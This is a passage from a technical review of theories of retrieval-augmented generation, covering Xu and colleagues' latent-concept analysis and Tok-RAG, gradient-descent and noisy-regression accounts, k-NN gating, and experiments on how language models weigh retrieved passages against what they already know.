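The document variable also affects training. Summing over every document in a large collection is too expensive, and keeping only the top few biases the training signal. Cao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving End-to-End Training of Retrieval-Augmented Generation Models via Joint Stochastic Approximation*, add a retriever that sees both the question and the correct answer during training. It proposes documents, which the program accepts or rejects so that they approximate samples from the posterior:

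p(z | x, y) ∝ p(z | x) × p(y | x, z)

With Mistral-7B as the generator, this raised accuracy on two sets of factual questions by a relative 4.1% over an earlier method that also used a posterior retriever.

*BRAG* (Movellan, Bilkhu and colleagues, 2026) infers a different hidden variable, the usefulness of each stored passage, which can change over time, for example when a newer passage makes an old one obsolete.

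In all these systems, the designers wrote the probabilistic model into the program. A language model that reads its retrieved passages in one prompt does not explicitly sum over documents. A Bayesian account of such a model has to assume implicit inference about something other than the choice of document.

### A concept that the passages share

Xu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *A Theory for Token-Level Harmonization in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, extend the 2021 theory to this case. They assume that the passages share a concept z∗, which the model infers from them. Let R be the list of n passages r₁, …, rₙ, let x be the question and the answer so far, and let y be the next token. The posterior predictive distribution splits into a part for z∗ and a part for everything else:

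p(y | R, x) = p(y | R, x, z∗) × p(z∗ | R, x) + Σ p(y | R, x, z) × p(z | R, x), summed over all other concepts z

Xu and colleagues attribute the z∗ part to the retrieved texts and the remaining sum to the model's own knowledge. This split does not fully separate the two, because R appears in both parts, and a passage that states the answer can raise the answer's probability under every concept.

As in the 2021 proof by Xie and colleagues, each concept's weight is its prior multiplied by a likelihood ratio relative to z∗, here written as exp(v(z)), where

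v(z) = log [ p(R, x | z) / p(R, x | z∗) ]

A negative v(z) means that the passages and the question favour z∗ over z.

A marker separates each passage from the next, and Xu and colleagues use the 2021 factorisation by delimiters to treat the passages as independent given the concept. They also treat the effect of x as a constant. The log likelihood ratio is then approximately a sum over passages:

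v(z) ≈ Σ log [ p(rᵢ | z) / p(rᵢ | z∗) ], summed over i = 1, …, n

Let p_R be the distribution that a language model would learn if it trained only on these passages. Replacing the average over passages with an expectation under p_R, then adding and subtracting log p_R, gives a difference of two KL divergences:

v(z) ≈ −n × [ KL(p_R ‖ p(· | z)) − KL(p_R ‖ p(· | z∗)) ]

Xu and colleagues call KL(p_R ‖ p(· | z)) the benefit of retrieval and KL(p_R ‖ p(· | z∗)) the detriment. They reason that if the passages are perfect, p_R is close to the truth, so a large distance between p_R and the model's knowledge means that the passages can add a lot. The detriment is large when the passages fit poorly even with the model's predictions under z∗, and Xu and colleagues interpret this poor fit as resistance from the model's existing knowledge.

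The 2021 proof uses the same two divergences without these names, but in that proof the divergence from the right concept cannot exceed the start error. Retrieved passages need not follow any concept the model has learned, so the detriment has no upper bound.

### One passage, two passages and a copy

Suppose someone asks, "Where do Jaguars come from?" One concept is text about the animal, and another, z∗, is text about the car maker. The question alone favours the animal by 9 to 1. The retriever then returns passages about the car maker, each 20 times as probable under z∗ as under the animal concept.

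One passage changes the odds to 20 to 9 in favour of z∗, a posterior of 0.69. Two passages change them to 400 to 9, a posterior of 0.98. In Xu and colleagues' terms, each passage's benefit exceeds its detriment by log 20, or 3.0 nats. If the model predicts "England" under z∗ and "the Americas" under the rival concept, the answer switches to "England" after the first passage.

Suppose both passages wrongly state that the car maker is German. They are still much more probable in text about cars than in text about animals. If the ratio is again 20, the posterior is again 0.98, and under z∗ the passages make "Germany" a likely answer. The calculation of benefit and detriment is the same as before. v(z) measures how strongly the passages influence the choice of concept, but not whether they are true.

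How strongly a passage supports the truth of its claim depends on a different ratio, the passage's probability if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. This ratio varies with the source's reliability. A concept could in principle include reliability, but Xu and colleagues' derivation does not separate reliability from topic.

The second passage might also be a copy of the first, as often happens on the web. By the chain rule, the joint probability of two passages is

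p(r₁, r₂ | z) = p(r₁ | z) × p(r₂ | r₁, z)

If copying is equally common under both concepts, the copy adds no evidence and the posterior should stay at 0.69. The independence approximation replaces p(r₂ | r₁, z) with p(r₂ | z), which counts the same evidence twice and raises the posterior to 0.98. With five copies of one page, the same approximation would give odds of more than 350,000 to 1.

This error comes from the approximation, not from Bayes' rule. A hidden Markov model can carry information from one passage to the next only through its current state, so it can hardly recognise a copy. A large language model has the whole first passage in its context and can give a word-for-word repetition a high probability under any concept. The independence assumption leaves out that ability, so the theory cannot predict how much a real model discounts duplicates.

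### What benefit and detriment measure

After deriving the expectation, Xu and colleagues drop the factor n and replace the expectation with the expression for a single passage, so the number of passages disappears from their later formulas. In the Jaguar example, the rival's weight relative to z∗ should fall by a factor of 20 after one passage and 400 after two, but without n it falls by a factor of 20 in both cases.

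Xu and colleagues' treatment of the joins between passages is harder to defend. In Xie and colleagues' proof, every join can add its own error, but Xu and colleagues combine the errors from all n passages into one constant. In the version published in 2025, they also allow a zero probability of moving to a delimiter state. A delimiter could then be impossible under z∗ but possible under a rival concept, and no finite error term would cover that.

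With a positive minimum, long passages would make these errors less important. Lewis and colleagues used passages of 100 words, or perhaps 130 tokens. If each token supplied 0.3 nats of evidence against the closest rival, one passage would supply 39 nats, far more than the join errors in the earlier examples. In this respect, retrieval suits the theory better than short demonstrations do. But that much evidence would also make the concept almost certain after one passage. Any improvement from a second passage would then have to come from the effect of its facts on p(y | R, x, z∗), which the theory barely covers.

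The names "benefit" and "detriment" can also mislead. A true report of a recent event may be very improbable under every concept the model has learned. Both divergences are then large, so the passage counts as both highly beneficial and highly detrimental. Their difference can still be small, because it depends only on how well the passage separates z from z∗. Each rival concept also has its own benefit, although the theorems treat benefit as a single number.

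The meaning of z∗ is also unclear. In an appendix, Xu and colleagues describe the detriment as a loss that shrinks as the model infers z∗ more accurately from the passages. If z∗ is the concept that fits the passages best, no other concept can have a smaller divergence from them, so the benefit can never be less than the detriment, whatever the passages contain. The comparison is informative only if z∗ is something other than the best fit, and Xu and colleagues do not specify what.

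### Three theorems about the next token

Benefit and detriment can't be calculated directly, so Xu and colleagues try to tell from a model's predictions whether benefit exceeds detriment. They compare three distributions for the next token: the model's prediction with the passages, its closed-book prediction, and the distribution p_R(y | x) of the passages themselves. They measure the distance between two distributions as the sum of the absolute differences between their token probabilities, which is 0 if the distributions are identical and 2 if no token has nonzero probability in both.

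Let D be the distance from the prediction with passages to p_R(y | x), and M the distance from the prediction with passages to the closed-book prediction. Write β for the posterior p(z∗ | R, x). The theorems state that:

- D differs from 1 − β by at most √(2 × detriment) (Theorem 1, slightly simplified: Xu and colleagues write 1 − β as the size of the sum over other concepts).
- Benefit minus detriment is approximately positively correlated with 1/D (Theorem 2).
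- Benefit exceeds detriment when D is smaller than M, equals it when D equals M, and is less than it when D is larger (Theorem 3).

Together they suggest a simple test. The passages do more good than harm if the prediction made with them is closer to their own distribution than to the closed-book distribution.

Theorem 1 fails because its proof assumes that the distance between p and β × q is at most β times the distance between p and q. If p and q are equal and β is 0.5, the first distance is 0.5 but the bound is zero. A similar step in Xie and colleagues' proof is valid because it averages distributions with weights that add up to one.

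The theorem itself is false in the same case. With no detriment and β = 0.5, it requires D to be exactly 0.5. But D is 0 if the other concepts predict the same tokens as the passages, and 1 if they predict entirely different tokens.

The proof also replaces a divergence between hidden states with a divergence between passages. Different hidden states can produce identical text, so the divergence between passages may be too small to serve as a bound. An upper bound that avoids both problems is

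D ≤ 2(1 − β) + β × √(2K)

where K is the KL divergence from p_R(y | x) to the model's prediction under z∗. If that prediction matches the passages exactly, K is zero. In the Jaguar example, D is then at most 0.62 after one passage and 0.04 after two. The repaired result is sensible but unsurprising: if the passages make z∗ nearly certain, and the model's prediction under z∗ agrees with them, the output follows the passages. There is no matching lower bound, because the other concepts might predict the same token anyway.

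**Theorem 2** rests on the bounds in Theorem 1. Xu and colleagues hold either the benefit or the detriment fixed, vary the other, and argue that both bounds on D fall as the difference grows. This is not always so. They write the lower bound, up to constants, as

exp(−(benefit − detriment)) − √(2 × detriment)

With a benefit of 1 nat, reducing the detriment from 0.5 to 0.1 raises this expression from −0.39 to −0.04. Even if both bounds fell, D could rise while staying between them.

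They also argue that the approximation becomes more accurate as the detriment grows, because 1 − β grows exponentially while the gap between the bounds grows only as a square root. But 1 − β is a probability and cannot exceed one. Once the detriment reaches 2 nats, the bounds allow any value of D from 0 to 2, so they are uninformative.

Theorem 3 matters most in practice, but its proof covers only one direction. The proof goes from equal benefit and detriment to the claim that the passages contain nothing new to the model, and from there to D = M. Equal divergences do not justify the first step, because two different distributions can be equally far from a third. The test also depends on the reverse implication, from the distances to the divergences, which the proof takes from Theorem 2.

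A case with two concepts shows where the test goes wrong. Suppose each concept makes a fixed prediction, and the prediction under z∗ matches the passages. The closed-book prediction gives z∗ a weight equal to its prior, π, and the passages raise that weight to β. Measured as a share of the distance between the two concepts' predictions, D is 1 − β and M is β − π. The test therefore favours the passages only if β is greater than (1 + π)/2. With a prior of 0.1, as in the Jaguar example, the results are:

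| Evidence for z∗ from all passages | Benefit minus detriment, in total (nats) | Posterior of z∗ | D | M | Test favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 1 | 1.6 | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.26 | closed-book |
| 11 to 1 | 2.4 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.45 | neither |
| 20 to 1 | 3.0 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.59 | passages |
| 400 to 1 | 6.0 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.88 | passages |

Benefit exceeds detriment in every row, so according to the theorem the test should always favour the passages. The test is too cautious here, because it requires evidence of more than 11 to 1, and would still require more than 3 to 1 with a prior of 0.5. When it does favour the passages, benefit does exceed detriment, but this means only that the passages have moved the model strongly towards z∗. The false passages about a German car maker would pass the test just as easily.

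### Choosing between two predictions

Xu and colleagues turn the test into a decoding method, Tok-RAG. The language model runs twice in parallel, once with the passages and once without. If both runs produce the same token, Tok-RAG keeps it. Otherwise, it uses the test to choose one of the two tokens and adds that token to the text in both runs. In their example, the question is who was the first Nigerian to win a Nobel Prize, and the runs produce different first words for the name, "Wole" and "Ernst".

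Two of the three distributions are the outputs of the two runs, but Xu and colleagues have to estimate the third, the passages' own distribution, from the model's internal activity. In LLaMA-2-7B, attention from the current position to the passages peaks at about layer 23 of 32. After that layer, the passages affect the word predictions much more. Xu and colleagues interpret this as the model first finding relevant text and then combining it with what it learned in training.

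The program picks a layer near this change. It scores each token in the passages by how much attention the token receives at that layer and by how similar the token is to the word whose score rises most between that layer and the output. It then combines these scores to estimate p_R(y | x).

The final comparison also differs from the one in the theorem, which uses distances between token probabilities. The program reduces each distribution to a weighted average of word vectors, the lists of numbers that represent words inside the model, and measures the angles between these averages. Two distributions can have similar average vectors while favouring different words, so even a correct proof of Theorem 3 would not guarantee that this procedure works.

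The practical results are nonetheless good. Xu and colleagues gave LLaMA-2-7B passages of varying quality for three question sets. The irrelevant passages were difficult ones, which the retriever had ranked among its top ten. The table compares the accuracy of ordinary retrieval-augmented generation with that of Tok-RAG:

| Question set | Passages | Ordinary | Tok-RAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | all irrelevant | 43.8% | 53.5% |
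| TriviaQA | none irrelevant | 81.9% | 85.7% |
| WebQuestions | all irrelevant | 23.9% | 32.9% |
| WebQuestions | none irrelevant | 53.1% | 57.3% |
| SQuAD | all irrelevant | 8.6% | 12.8% |
| SQuAD | none irrelevant | 67.2% | 68.1% |

Tok-RAG also did better than five other methods designed to handle poor passages, although some of its leads were small. For example, with no irrelevant passages on WebQuestions, it scored 57.3% and Self-RAG, which trains the model to judge the passages it retrieves, scored 57.0%. Its advantage over ordinary retrieval was larger on a task that asks for a missing fact about a named subject, where accuracy rose from 55.6% to 68.7%.

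The comparison lacks a closed-book score. When every passage is irrelevant, the obvious strategy is to ignore them all, and closed-book accuracy measures how well that works. Without it, readers cannot tell whether Tok-RAG, at 53.5% on TriviaQA, recovers most or only a little of the accuracy lost to the bad passages.

Xu and colleagues also tested the choice between tokens directly. They collected cases in which exactly one of the two runs predicted the correct next token, and checked whether the test identified it. They report the AUC, which here is the probability that a random case where the passages helped scores higher than a random case where they hurt. Guessing gives 50%. For LLaMA-2-7B, the results were:

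| Text | Tok-RAG | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| WikiText | 81.9% | 75.0% |
| ASQA | 77.0% | 71.2% |
| Natural Questions | 70.5% | 69.7% |
| Biographies | 64.1% | 63.8% |

The alternatives compared how confident or consistent the two runs were. Tok-RAG was clearly better on two of the four datasets and barely better on the others. On Natural Questions, its AUC was about 58% for OPT-6.7B and Mistral-7B, not far above chance.

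Running the model twice increased memory use by 37%, from 17.5 to 24.0 gigabytes, and running time by about 15%. Xu and colleagues call this a small increase, which is fair for time but less so for memory. The method also needs access to the model's internal layers, so users of closed models cannot apply it.

### What the gains support

Tok-RAG's results are good evidence that comparing the two runs with the passages helps to identify the better token. They are much weaker evidence for the theory behind the method, because the program never estimates z∗, its posterior or either KL divergence. A simpler explanation is that when the model's prediction resembles words it has just found in the passages, those words are probably relevant, whereas irrelevant passages contain few suitable words. The comparison would then be useful whether or not the model infers a shared concept.

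The experiments also can't separate a passage's influence on the prediction from its truth, because the passages for the question sets came from Wikipedia. A passage that addressed the question was usually right, and so was a token that followed it. Convincing false passages are a different hazard from irrelevant ones. A false passage that strongly shifts the prediction should pass the test for the same reason a true one does.

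Experiments with known concepts would test the theory more directly. Researchers could generate passages from a known mixture, calculate v(z) exactly, and check whether the test's result changes when benefit exceeds detriment. They could also add copies of a passage. The independence approximation would gain support if a copy shifted a model's predictions as much as an independent passage with the same evidence did, and lose support if the copy barely shifted them.

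The experiments used OPT-6.7B, LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B, which date from 2022 and 2023 and are far weaker than current models. Newer models may make different mistakes with passages, so the size of the gains is a poor guide to what Tok-RAG would achieve with them. *Guaranteeing Knowledge Integration with Joint Decoding for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhao, 2026) also merges, token by token, an answer from the model's own knowledge with one trained to favour the retrieved evidence. It reports accuracy gains of up to 12.1% on five sets of questions.

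## Retrieval theories without a latent concept

Several theories of retrieval leave out the shared concept that Xu and colleagues assumed. They treat a retrieved text as a data point in a regression or a neighbour of the question and calculate how much it should change the answer.

### One step of gradient descent

Gradient descent, the usual way to train a neural network, computes how a small change in each weight would affect the error, then adjusts every weight slightly to reduce it. *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022) proposed that a transformer can do something equivalent while processing a prompt, even though its stored weights stay fixed.

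The simplest case is linear regression, where each output y is a weighted sum of the numbers in the input x. If the regression weights start at zero, one step of gradient descent on the squared error leads to this prediction for a new input x:

ŷ = η × Σ yᵢ (xᵢ · x), summed over the examples in the prompt

Here η is the step size, and xᵢ · x is large when the two inputs point the same way. Linear attention, which doesn't make attention weights add up to one, can compute this sum exactly, with the inputs xᵢ as keys, the outputs yᵢ as values, and x as the query.

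Suppose the true rule is y = 2x and the prompt contains the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4). With a step size of 0.1, one step gives a slope of 0.1 × (2 + 8) = 1.0, and a second step, in a second layer, would raise it to 1.5. But the same step size can be too large for another prompt. If the pair (2, 4) appears two more times, a single step gives a slope of 2.6, which is steeper than the true slope of 2.

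Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma (2023), in *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner*, studied one layer of linear attention trained on random regression tasks with standard Gaussian inputs. They showed that the layer that minimises the training loss performs exactly one step of gradient descent. Under mild conditions, it still performs a step of gradient descent for linear regression when the true function is nonlinear. The architecture therefore partly determines the algorithm, whereas the 2021 proof by Xie and colleagues applies to any architecture.

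*In-Context Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) extended the result to retrieval. In its model, the prediction is W₁x₁ + W₂x₂, where x₁ describes the query and x₂ describes what the system retrieved for it. One layer of linear attention can reproduce the effect of one gradient step on W₁ and W₂. However, the step is computed from the prediction error on each item in the context, so each item must include its correct output, which a retrieved passage does not have. The theorem therefore explains how solved examples could change a model's use of passages, but not how a passage informs an answer.

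In synthetic linear tasks, a trained attention layer closely matched the gradient step. After the researchers added nonlinear layers and switched to real datasets, the match was good for bicycle rentals, whose features had a limited range, but weaker for Californian house prices, which include extreme values. Li, Huang and colleagues do not claim that large language models perform gradient descent while processing a prompt, but they used the idea to design a small network that predicts useful weight changes from three solved examples. The network raised the average accuracy of Qwen 2.5-7B on seven question sets from 34.2% to 36.7%. This experiment doesn't test what an unmodified model does.

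### Retrieved texts as noisy examples

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation as Noisy In-Context Learning* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) treats each retrieved text as a solved example whose input resembles the query. A prompt contains m ordinary examples with independent inputs and n retrieved ones. Each retrieved input is the query plus a random offset with variance δ² in each of d dimensions. All examples share the same regression weights β. The noise in their outputs has variance σ² for ordinary examples and σᵣ² for retrieved ones.

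The predictor is a layer of linear attention trained only on ordinary examples. Its weights stay fixed when retrieval begins, apart from an adjustment for the length of the prompt:

ŷ = s × Σ yᵢ (xᵢ · x), with s = m / [(m + d + 1)(m + n)]

The expected squared error has three parts. One is the noise in the answer itself, which no method can remove. Another is variance, the error caused by noise in the examples. The third is bias, the error that would remain if the examples had no noise. When δ² is small, the last two are at most of the order of

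variance: dmσ² / (m + n)² + d²nσᵣ² / (m + n)²

bias: ‖β‖² × [d/m + d² × (n / (m + n))²]

where ‖β‖² is the sum of the squared regression weights. As retrieved examples accumulate, the variance eventually falls towards zero, but the bias approaches a constant of the order of d²‖β‖². With ordinary examples alone, both would vanish as m grew. Guo and colleagues conclude that retrieval has an intrinsic ceiling, a limit on accuracy that more retrieved texts cannot overcome.

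### Correct examples that raise the error

A calculation with their exact formula shows the source of the ceiling. It assumes ten dimensions, 50 ordinary examples and no noise. Every retrieved input equals the query exactly, so each retrieved example contains the right answer. The table gives the average prediction for a query of typical length, as a multiple of the right answer, and the mean squared error as a fraction of ‖β‖². The last column gives the error when the scale s is chosen separately for each number of retrieved examples.

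| Retrieved examples | Average prediction | Error, original scale | Error, best scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 1.10 | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 1.24 | 0.29 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 2.05 | 2.30 | 0.09 |
| Unlimited | 8.2 | 94 | 0.14 |

Without retrieval, the layer's predictions average 82% of the right answer. An ordinary example adds the right answer to the sum once, on average, but a copy of the query adds it about ten times, because its input matches the query in all ten dimensions. One copy almost exactly corrects the shortfall, and further copies make the prediction too large.

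Fifty noiseless examples are more than enough to determine ten regression weights, so an ideal predictor would make no error in any row, and poor evidence cannot explain the rise in error. Rescaling the output removes nearly all of the added error, although no single scale suits both long and short queries. The limit comes mostly from applying a layer to prompts unlike those it was trained on, so "intrinsic" is too strong a word for it.

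The benefit is also small when ordinary examples are plentiful. Guo and colleagues show that, with little noise, the best number of retrieved examples is about one, and the improvement from it shrinks as 1/m², where m is the number of ordinary examples. With 500 ordinary examples instead of 50, one perfect copy reduces the error only from 0.0215 to 0.0211.

Similarity between the examples and the query misleads the frozen layer, but it makes the examples more valuable to a layer trained on such prompts. Li, Rawat and Oymak (2024), in *Fine-grained Analysis of In-context Linear Estimation*, let the layer's weights adapt to prompts in which every example has a correlation of α with the query. If the correlation is weak, n such examples in d dimensions are worth about (α²d + 1) × n ordinary ones. With 100 dimensions and a correlation of 0.2, 20 retrieved examples are worth about 100 ordinary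 ones.

### Noise that grows with distance

The results so far assume uniform noise, so every retrieved text is equally reliable whatever its rank. Guo and colleagues also analyse noise that grows with distance. In this case, the offset variance of the example ranked i and the noise variance of its output are both proportional to i^q. With q = 1, the tenth example has ten times the noise variance of the first.

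Under this assumption, the frozen layer's variance scales as n^(2q−1), so with more examples it falls if q is below ½ and rises without limit if q is above ½. Its bias grows without limit for any positive q. Uniform noise therefore leads to a constant error in the long run, while distance-dependent noise can make the error arbitrarily large.

In another version, each example has either low or high noise, and high noise becomes more likely with distance from the query. Limiting the noise this way helps, but the variance still grows without bound when q exceeds 1, because the inputs keep getting further away.

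Lad and Hao (2026), in *Retrieval-Guided Fine-Tuning as Noisy Estimation*, trace the problem to how the layer combines examples. They compare uniform attention with ordinary least squares, which fits the regression weights directly. As retrieved examples accumulate, the variance of least squares approaches

dσ² (q + 1)² / [(2q + 1) n]

which falls towards zero for every q. Uniform attention fails even when every example comes from the right task, but in their simulations it becomes stable once the examples are weighted by reliability.

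This comparison makes least squares look more robust than it is. A distant example has a noisier output, but its input also varies more, which makes it more informative about the regression weights. The two effects cancel in this model, so every example is equally informative. If the noise grew but the spread of the inputs did not, plain least squares would also get worse with more examples once q exceeded 1. The safe method is to give noisier examples less weight, as Bayes' rule does when the noise levels are known.

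Lad and Hao leave open whether a trained attention layer can learn such weights. *Gating is Weighting* shows that gated linear attention, a family of architectures that includes Mamba, can at least implement gradient descent with a different weight for each token.

Guo and colleagues compared their theory with two retrieval-based language models, ATLAS and RAVEN, but the agreement is loose at best. As they added retrieved question-answer pairs, accuracy rose and then fell, which fits noise that grows with rank. With Wikipedia passages, accuracy rose slowly but steadily. Guo and colleagues attribute this to uniform noise, but their theorem puts the best number of retrieved texts near one in that case, so it does not predict a steady rise. The tests also included no ordinary examples (m = 0), and in that case the formula makes every prediction zero.

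### A gate for each query

Biau and Boyer (2026), in *A note on k-NN gating in RAG*, consider how much a system should rely on retrieval for each query. Their system has a fixed language model and a memory of labelled examples. For a query x, it finds the k nearest neighbours in memory and uses the share of neighbours with each label as a second prediction, r(y | x). A gate λ, between 0 and 1, mixes the two:

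p(y | x) = (1 − λ) × p_LM(y | x) + λ × r(y | x)

A trust weight, w(x), measures how close the neighbours are. It is the average of exp(−distance²), so it is 1 when all the neighbours coincide with the query and approaches 0 as they move away. If the gate must choose one source outright, the best rule is to use retrieval when

retrieval's expected log penalty + ζ × (1 − w(x)) < the language model's expected log penalty

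The constant ζ controls how heavily the system penalises distant neighbours. For example, suppose the right answer is "England", the language model gives it a probability of 0.4, and seven of ten neighbours have that label. The log penalties are 0.92 for the model and 0.36 for retrieval. With ζ = 1 and every neighbour at distance 0.5, the distance penalty adds 0.22 to retrieval's total, making it 0.58, so the system chooses retrieval over the model. If the neighbours are at distance 1, the distance penalty rises to 0.63, and the system keeps the model's answer because retrieval's total is now 0.99.

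The rule describes what an ideal gate would do, because calculating the expected penalties requires the true probabilities of the answers. A real system would have to estimate the penalties.

Biau and Boyer tested the gate on images of handwritten digits, using a simple classifier, trained on partly wrong labels, instead of a language model. The gated system was right 95.4% of the time, compared with 94.4% for retrieval alone and 93.3% for the classifier alone. The lead over retrieval alone is about five of the 540 test images. When they added strong noise to the test images, this lead grew to about five percentage points. They explain how they chose ζ, but not how the gate estimated the two penalties for test images.

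### Where the predictions differ

On the latent-concept account, correct passages should not make an ideal predictor worse on average, but Guo and colleagues' frozen layer starts to get worse after one or two perfect examples.

In Biau and Boyer's model, the effect of adding neighbours depends on the size of the memory. More neighbours reduce the effect of chance on the label shares, but in a fixed memory they also come from further away, so error can fall and then rise. A growing memory can supply neighbours that are both numerous and close. An error curve that falls and then rises is therefore weak evidence for any one theory, especially since the latent-concept account also allows for harm from misleading joins between passages.

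The theories differ more in how they treat irrelevant passages. Under Bayes' rule, a passage that is equally probable under every concept doesn't affect which concept is chosen, but a passage about a different subject can favour the wrong one. In the gradient-descent account, an example's effect depends on how well its input matches the query's, whether or not it belongs to the same task, and is zero if the two inputs are orthogonal. The gate reduces the influence of irrelevant passages if they are far from the query, so it depends on a good measure of distance.

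In Guo and colleagues' model, every example follows the right regression weights, so no text is truly irrelevant. Lad and Hao consider data from the wrong task. If a system fits one regression to m examples from the right task and n from the wrong one, the added squared error is at least (n / (m + n))² times the squared distance between the two tasks' regression weights. With equal numbers of examples, the added error is at least a quarter of that squared distance. A Bayesian predictor that allowed for two tasks could instead try to tell them apart.

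When Li, Huang and colleagues replaced all five passages with passages retrieved for other questions, Qwen 2.5-7B answered 19.1% of questions correctly, about the same as the 18.9% it achieved with no passages. A rule that always acted on every passage would probably do worse.

None of these theories provides a reliable way to recognise a convincing false passage. As with Xu and colleagues' benefit and detriment, a passage can be influential without being true. In Guo and colleagues' model, a false text is one with a large random error, and these errors are independent and average out. The model therefore also leaves out errors that websites copy from one another.

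Biau and Boyer show that false labels in memory do not reduce the trust weight, because the weight depends only on distance. Their ideal gate would still reject neighbours with false labels, but only because it already has the true answer probabilities. They also treat disagreement with nearby evidence as a sign of hallucination, so a language model that correctly contradicted a false memory would look unreliable.

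### Where the accounts agree, and how to separate them

Despite these differences, linear regression also has a hidden variable, the regression weights, and ridge regression is the Bayesian solution when their prior and the noise are Gaussian. With one input variable and a prior variance of 1, its slope is

Σ xᵢyᵢ / (Σ xᵢ² + σ²)

The gradient step multiplies the same numerator by a constant η instead of dividing it by a quantity that depends on the inputs. In the earlier example with a true slope of 2, a noise variance of 1 gives a ridge estimate of 10/6, or 1.67. Adding two more copies of the pair (2, 4) raises the ridge estimate to 26/14, or 1.86, whereas the gradient step overshoots to 2.6.

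Mahankali and colleagues show that the layer's training loss is a constant plus the average squared distance between its regression weights and the ridge solution. Training therefore pushes the layer towards the ridge solution, which is the Bayesian answer. With several input variables, computing that answer requires a matrix inversion that one layer of linear attention cannot perform, so the layer approximates it by gradient descent. They also cite experiments in which larger transformers learned ridge regression itself.

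The gate could also be Bayesian. If λ were the posterior probability that the memory, not the language model, gives the right distribution for the query, the mixture would be a posterior predictive distribution, averaged over two hypotheses. Biau and Boyer instead choose λ to minimise an objective that includes a penalty for distance.

Researchers could distinguish between these accounts by training a small transformer on ordinary regression examples, then adding solved copies of the query to its prompt and recording the size and accuracy of its predictions. In the case calculated above, a frozen gradient step would overshoot by 24% on average after three copies, while ridge regression would not overshoot. Ordinary attention is less prone to this error because its weights add up to one, so many copies of one value still average to that value. If deeper networks with ordinary attention did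 not overshoot, Guo and colleagues' ceiling would probably apply only to linear attention.

A similar experiment could mark each example with its noise level. With the inputs held fixed, a Bayesian predictor gives an example with four times the noise variance of another a quarter of the weight, whereas uniform attention weights the two equally.

Testing the gate against the latent-concept account requires some passages that are close to the question but give little evidence about the concept, and others that are farther away but give more. For the question "Where do Jaguars come from?", one passage could repeat the question's words without indicating whether it concerns the animal or the car, and another could describe car factories in different words. A gate based on distance would give the first passage more weight, but on the latent-concept account the second should change the answer more.

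## When retrieved passages help and when they mislead

If a language model treats retrieved passages as evidence, its closed-book answer (the one it gives without them) reflects its prior. The latent-concept account predicts that passages should change a confident closed-book answer less than an uncertain one, and add little when the model already knows the answer. Unrelated passages should do little harm because they don't support a competing concept, but passages that resemble an answer can mislead the model. Passages that agree should reinforce one another.

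Most experiments on these predictions use competing facts, such as two answers to the same question, rather than competing kinds of text. They test whether models weigh evidence roughly as Bayes' rule requires, but reveal little about whether the hidden variable is a concept.

### Confident answers

In the Jaguar example, one passage raised the car maker's probability from 0.10 to 0.69. If the question had favoured the animal by 99 to 1 instead of 9 to 1, the same passage would have raised that probability only to 0.17.

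*ClashEval* (2024) measured what models do when either their closed-book answer or the passage is right, but not both:

| Model | Passage wrong: kept own answer | Passage wrong: followed passage | Passage right: followed passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 58.5% | 31.3% | 90.1% |
| Claude Sonnet | 43.6% | 40.1% | 88.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 38.8% | 49.0% | 86.0% |
| GPT-4o | 32.7% | 60.8% | 90.3% |
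| GPT-3.5 | 23.7% | 62.6% | 84.1% |

All five models, which are now old, followed right passages much more often than wrong ones. The prior could explain this, since models are probably less confident in their wrong answers. The likelihood could also explain some or all of it, since a true passage fits better with everything else a model has learned and is therefore more plausible as a text.

A clearer test varies what the model knows and keeps the evidence the same. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, asked language models to judge whether claims were true. Some false claims contradicted known facts, while others concerned invented people, about whom the models could know nothing. The table gives the share of false claims that each model accepted, with no news report in the prompt or with three identical ones:

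| Model | Known fact, no report | Known fact, three reports | Invented person, three reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| phi4 | 7% | 24% | 90% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6% | 31% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6% | 16% | 76% |

Without a report, the models accepted at most 1% of the claims about invented people, a lower rate than for false claims about known facts. With one, they accepted far more of the claims about invented people than of the false claims about known facts. A model can reject a claim because it contradicts something it learned or because nothing supports it, and only the first reason reflects a confident prior. The results agree well with the prediction.

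The same resistance led the models to reject true information. When three reports described a legitimate update to a known fact, phi4 accepted 20% of the updates, Flash 39% and Pro 11%. A Bayesian judge would have the same difficulty, because nothing in the reports distinguishes an update from a lie.

Models seem to give less weight to how reliable a source is. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models generally kept initially correct answers, but hardly updated more for reliable sources than for unreliable ones. The size of an update had a correlation of 0.03 with the source's reliability and 0.07 with its popularity. In the basic version of the test, however, a user reported the source's claim, and models could reasonably discount such hearsay.

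### Knowledge and model size

A passage should help most when the model cannot answer without it. In *How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG*, Yeh and Li (2026) sorted 200 questions from each of four datasets by whether a model could answer them without passages. Given one relevant passage, an instruction-tuned Gemma3-27B correctly answered 90.4% of the known TriviaQA questions and 65.2% of the unknown ones. On PopQA, which asks about more obscure subjects, the figures were 91.0% and 70.5%.

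Without a passage, Gemma answered 75% of the TriviaQA questions correctly but only 33% of the PopQA ones. Weighted by these shares, the results imply that a relevant passage would raise accuracy to roughly 84% on TriviaQA and 77% on PopQA, gains of about 9 and 44 points. This fits the prediction, although accuracy on questions Gemma already answered correctly could only stay the same or fall.

A passage that confirms the right answer should make a Bayesian predictor more confident, even when accuracy cannot improve. Yeh and Li tested this on questions that models answered correctly both with and without a relevant passage. The average log probability of the answer rose significantly in seven of twelve combinations of model and dataset. The increase was significant for all three models on TriviaQA and StrategyQA, but for none on Natural Questions.

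In *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch to control what the models had learned. The models had 30 million to 3 billion weights and were trained on up to 100 billion tokens of web text. For each question, a retriever supplied five passages from a collection of up to 20 billion tokens.

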